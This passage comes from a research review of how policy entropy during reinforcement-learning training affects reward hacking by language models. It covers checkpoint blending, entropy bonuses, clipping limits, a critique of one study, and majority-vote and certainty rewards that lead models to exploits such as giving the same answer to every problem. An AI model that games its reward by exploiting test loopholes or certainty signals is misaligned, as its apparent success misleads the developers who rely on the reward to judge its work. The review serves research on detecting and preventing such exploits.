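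Zhou and Li gave the trained model first calculations that the base model had used but the trained model had stopped using. The trained model then reached the right answer in 85% of attempts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 71% on the harder MATH500, where longer solutions leave more room for error after the first step.

*Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) found much more variation between models. It supplied 15 proof outlines to models that write computer-checked proofs. With the outlines, one model trained by reinforcement learning solved 17 more problems, another solved only one more, and a model trained without reinforcement learning solved about ten fewer.

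### Using an earlier checkpoint

Zhou and Li also tried to recover solutions by blending layers 20 to 28 of the step-275 checkpoint with the same layers from step 50. On 100 problems with 64 attempts each, coverage rose from 11.1% to 15.2%. The rise in accuracy from 27.8% to 30.5% was within the margin of error. Splitting the attempts evenly between the two checkpoints raised coverage further, to 21.1%, but lowered accuracy to 16.1%. Asking the model for a different method raised coverage only to 12.5%, and a higher sampling temperature only to 12.7%.

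To recover from reward hacking, a developer could try the same blend with a checkpoint from before the exploit began. The earlier parameters might make honest openings more likely, but the exploit could also survive the blend. Returning to the earlier checkpoint instead of blending, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, avoids this uncertainty but requires repeating some training. Either way, the developer would also have to close the loophole, since the model could otherwise learn the exploit again.

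Saved rollouts are another possible source of honest solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that replay, which reuses earlier rollouts in later updates, kept models using several correct solutions throughout training. Without replay, smaller models came close to producing a single solution per problem on one task. Once the loophole is closed, a model could learn from honest solutions saved before the exploit took over, without first having to produce a new one. But rollouts saved for their high reward would include hacks, so the developer would have to rescore them with the repaired tests before using them.

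## What happens to reward hacking when entropy is deliberately raised or lowered?

Raising entropy would probably help a model find rare exploits, and might help it stop using an exploit after the loophole closes. Neither effect has good direct evidence. A limited search found no study that held entropy at different levels, planted an exploit of known rarity, and measured how often the model found it, how far it spread and how quickly it went away.

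Entropy also falls when a model learns to solve its tasks without reward hacking. If a run ends with low entropy and a high hack rate, the low entropy may have caused the hacking, resulted from it or merely accompanied it. To find out which, researchers have to change entropy and keep everything else the same.

If the limiting claim is right, a model trained with high entropy will find more of the rare exploits. If the entrenchment claim is right, high entropy will keep a model that has found an exploit producing some honest solutions, and the model will return to them faster once the exploit stops earning reward.

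### Raising the upper clipping limit

DAPO keeps entropy up with *clip-higher*, which raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. Suppose a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 commits the model to an exploit, and its probability rises by as much as clipping allows in every batch. The token would reach a probability of one half after about 47 batches under the lower limit and about 35 under the higher one. Clip-higher would speed up the growth of a rare honest approach just as much.

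The same clipping limit can have opposite effects on entropy in different training software. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that a common 16-bit number format rounds probabilities so that rare tokens reach the upper limit too soon. When they trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO on AppWorld, a set of tasks for agents that use tools, entropy collapsed. After they fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose rapidly. A study of reward hacking therefore has to measure entropy rather than infer it from the clipping limit.

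Golechha and colleagues needed a higher limit to produce hacking without hints, but this result does not isolate the effect of entropy. They also needed larger groups, and Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts alone can make hacking start earlier. A higher limit also helps an exploit spread after the model has found it.

### Entropy bonuses

An *entropy bonus* rewards variety directly. The model maximises

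expected reward + λH

where H is policy entropy and λ sets the strength of the bonus. If training reached the best policy for this objective, the probability of each output would be proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is its reward. Two outputs with the same reward would become equally likely, however rare one of them was at the start.

Unlike an entropy bonus, a KL penalty preserves the starting ratio between outputs that earn the same reward. Suppose a hack and an honest solution earn the same reward, but the hack starts with a probability of 0.001 and the honest solution with 0.3. At the optimum, the hack would still be 300 times rarer under a KL penalty, but the two would be equally common under an entropy bonus. The bonus could therefore make a rare hack common, but also keep it from completely replacing honest solutions.

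That protection disappears if the hack earns noticeably more reward than the honest solution. With λ = 0.01, a hack that earns 0.1 more reward would become about 22,000 times as likely as the honest solution.

The strength of the bonus is also hard to set. The table shows the best policy when one hack and one honest solution each earn a reward of 1, while 1,000 different failing programs earn 0.

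| λ | Hack | Honest solution | All failing programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 50% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 48.9% | 48.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.2 | 11.4% | 11.4% | 77.1% |

In an example with 1,000 ways to fail, doubling the weight on the entropy bonus, λ, from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the optimal model from one that nearly always earns the reward to one that usually fails. Real training applies the bonus token by token and stops well before the optimum, but a real model can also fail in far more than 1,000 ways.

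Mistral ran into this kind of instability while developing its first reasoning model. In *Magistral*, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested an entropy bonus on a 3-billion-parameter model. Entropy fell despite the bonus on mathematics problems, but the same λ made it rise far too high on a mixture of mathematics and code. A higher clipping limit worked better on both datasets, so they used that instead of the bonus and adjusted it between 1.26 and 1.28 during the main run to keep entropy stable.

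*SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that both an entropy bonus and a raised upper clipping limit could harm performance if too strong. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, increasing the bonus coefficient λ from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 51.7 to 47.2, and an upper clipping limit of 1.5 gave 46.7. A strong bonus could therefore lower the hack rate by making the model less capable overall, including at writing working exploits, so any experiment would also have to measure how well the model does the task without hacking.

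### Holding entropy near a target

More recent methods, including ADAPO and REPO from Petrenko and colleagues, adjust the pressure on entropy as training proceeds. ADAPO raises the upper clipping limit slightly when entropy is below its starting level, for example from 1.28 to 1.294, and lowers it slightly when entropy is above, always keeping it between 1.2 and 1.32. REPO changes the advantages so that unlikely tokens gain more from a success and lose less from a failure. At the strongest setting of one version, a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would gain about 46% more than usual from a success if another token was almost certain.

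*SCOPE-RL* lets the developer choose a target entropy. When entropy is too low, the method draws extra rollouts at a higher sampling temperature and reinforces those that earn the reward. When entropy is too high, it draws them at a lower temperature. The extra rollouts make up less than 2% of the total. Changing the temperature of all the rollouts, by contrast, did not prevent collapse.

None of these methods distinguishes a rare legitimate solution from a rare exploit. If a task has a loophole, an unusual rollout that earns the reward may well be a hack, and REPO and *SCOPE-RL* would both give it extra reinforcement.

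The published tests measure performance on ordinary tasks. In Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, the policy lost nearly 90% of its entropy under GRPO, while ADAPO and REPO kept entropy steady and scored higher on AppWorld and competition mathematics than the methods they modify. *SCOPE-RL* did best at a moderate entropy target. Its average score was 53.0 at a target of 0.25, 54.8 at 0.5, 53.5 at 0.75 and 53.1 at 1.0, compared with 51.6 for GRPO.

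*SCOPE-RL* also made rare successes easier to find. With 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 24 before training, 22 after GRPO and 26 after *SCOPE-RL*. If exploits behave like other rare successes, this indirectly supports the limiting claim.

Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either mathematics or AppWorld, then switched it to the other. Models that had lost their entropy under GRPO learned the second task less well than those trained with DAPO or REPO. This result bears on entrenchment because repairing a loophole also changes what earns reward, so a collapsed policy might adapt more slowly to the repair. But a new task is a bigger change than a repaired test, and the training methods differed in more than their effect on entropy.

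*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* reports that entropy regularisation and a KL penalty only marginally changed a model's search for loopholes. Lowering the sampling temperature slowed the search most consistently, as the limiting claim predicts, but the model could still find many loopholes even under aggressive settings. The study measured how many historical rule amendments the model's loopholes matched, so the result does not show what would happen to an exploit with a known, very low base rate.

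### Does cautious training increase hacking by lowering entropy?

*Pessimism's Paradox*, from June 2026, proposes that cautious training leaves a model with low entropy and therefore more prone to reward hacking. In the first stage of the experiment, the researchers used Direct Preference Optimisation to train a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on UltraFeedback, a public dataset that marks the better response in each pair. They trained three versions, with the coefficient β, which controls how strongly training holds the policy near a reference model, set to 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38.

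In the second stage, each version answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K and received a reward from three smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same preference data to score responses. To measure hacking damage, the researchers divided this learned reward and the share of correct answers each by its starting value, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive differences.

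| β | Entropy before second stage | Change in entropy | Disagreement among reward models | Hacking damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.81–0.82 | −0.004 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 0.81–0.82 | About 0 | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 0.81–0.82 | +0.0025 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The proposed explanation is that cautious training lowers entropy, which makes the model's responses less varied. This would cause the reward models to disagree more about the responses, and further training would exploit that disagreement.

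The entropy measurements do not support the start of this chain. The three versions began the second stage with almost the same entropy, which then rose slightly in the most cautious version. The earlier claim that this version lost more entropy than the least cautious one comes from the paper's account of the mechanism, but the measurements contradict it. The mathematical argument is also inconsistent, because the main text states that entropy cannot rise as β increases, while the proof in the appendix concludes that it cannot fall.

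The design would not isolate entropy even if the versions had differed more, because β also scales the KL penalty in the second stage. The most cautious version had a KL coefficient nearly eight times as large as the least cautious one, before an adjustment for how far the policy had moved. Either stage could therefore have caused a difference in hacking.

The damage measure is also unstable. The difference between reward and accuracy was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means that accuracy had grown more than the learned reward. For the least cautious version, the difference reached about −3 million, probably because measured accuracy started at zero. The formula would then divide by about 0.0000001, and a later accuracy of 36% would be enough to produce that figure.

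The paper reports only three training runs, one for each β. Three unrelated numbers would come out in increasing order one time in six. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that cautious training increases hacking, and almost no evidence about the effect of entropy.

### When certainty or agreement is the reward

A model can exploit a reward by collapsing its entropy if the reward measures how certain the model is or how much its answers agree. Developers use such rewards when they have no answer key. Zhang and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that answers "0" to every problem.

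He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse a reward of 1 for any rollout that gives the most common answer in its group and 0 for the rest. If each update reached its optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient β, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by

e^(1/β)

With β = 1, an answer with a probability of 0.40 would rise to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three updates. Real updates move the probability only part of the way toward these values. He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1, whether or not the answer is right, if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely.

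In the limit, the policy gives only one answer, so entropy over answers falls to zero. It keeps all its ways of reaching that answer, in their original proportions, so the wording can still vary.

In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems, training on majority votes at first worked as well as training on the true answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Entropy fell faster than with true answers. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Other rewards for certainty led to different exploits. Rewarding low average token entropy produced repetitive text, and rewarding the probability of the whole output produced very short answers.

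The researchers also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding it for certainty. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. This is close to what the entrenchment claim describes, but here the reward itself favours whatever is already likely, unlike an ordinary test suite.

That analysis treats each problem separately, so it does not explain why a model would give the same answer to every problem. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to parameters that all the problems share. In Ding's mathematical model, each of N problems has a parameter of its own, which receives 1/N of the training signal, while one shared parameter receives the signal from all of them. With more problems, each one settles on its own answer more slowly, so a shared preference has longer to take over. In simulations,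 this happened when

w²NG > 2.6 (approximately)

where w is the strength of the shared parameter and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If the model initially gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, G is about 0.51. The threshold is then about 500 problems for w = 0.1 and about 130 for w = 0.2. This fits the finding by He and colleagues that training was stable with up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more.

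Ding also tried to prevent the collapse with an entropy bonus that rewarded varied answers across a batch. In a small Transformer, a strong enough bonus kept the model from giving every problem the same answer. But the model then adopted another shared pattern, and accuracy still suffered. Raising one kind of entropy blocked one exploit without making the reward a better measure of correctness.

Experiments with rewards for certainty also give the best available evidence on whether a collapsed policy is harder to retrain. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems and compared four of these rewards with GRPO on real tests.

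| After 100 steps | Rewards for certainty | GRPO with real tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 731–1,049 tokens | About 5,300 tokens |
| Entropy estimated from sampled tokens | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |

Responses averaged about 7,300 tokens at step 10. Rewarding certainty helped at first. One certainty reward brought accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, to 16.6% at step 30, while GRPO reached 15.4% by step 100. With another certainty reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

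The researchers then trained checkpoints from the run with that second reward for 40 steps using GRPO with real tests. The step 50 checkpoint reached 15.1%, about the same as GRPO from scratch, but the checkpoints from steps 80 and 105 reached only 12.5% and 12.0%.

This is what the entrenchment claim predicts, and Jin, Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the loss of variety that training needs. But the later checkpoints had also stopped writing long reasoning, which could have limited their recovery at any level of entropy. Forty steps may also have been too few for them to recover fully.

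### How to test both claims

Researchers already have most of what they need for a direct test. *SCOPE-RL* can hold entropy at a chosen level, and the programming tasks that Deng and colleagues built include planted loopholes and a way to label every rollout.

The planted exploit would have to be much rarer than those in most existing experiments. In the earlier illustration, a falling probability hardly changed the chance of finding an exploit that started at 9 in 10,000, but it cut the chance of finding one that started at 1 in 100,000 from 92% to 12%. Ten runs under each condition would probably be enough to detect a difference that large.

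An exploit's probability can change even while entropy stays high, so the researchers would also have to estimate that probability, for example with EleutherAI's method of starting the model's reasoning for it. They would need at least two ways of controlling entropy, because each method could affect hacking in other ways. *SCOPE-RL* gives extra reinforcement to rewarded rollouts, including hacks, and might increase hacking for that reason alone. ADAPO adds no rollouts, but its higher clipping limit can also help an exploit spread. Runs with a low entropy target would show whether lowering entropy has the opposite effect to raising it.

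To test entrenchment, the researchers could wait until the exploit dominates and then copy the model. They would close the loophole for one set of copies, raise entropy in some of them and leave it low in the others, and count the steps until legitimate solutions return. For a second set, they would raise entropy but leave the loophole open, to test whether higher entropy alone can reduce the model's use of an exploit that still earns the full reward.
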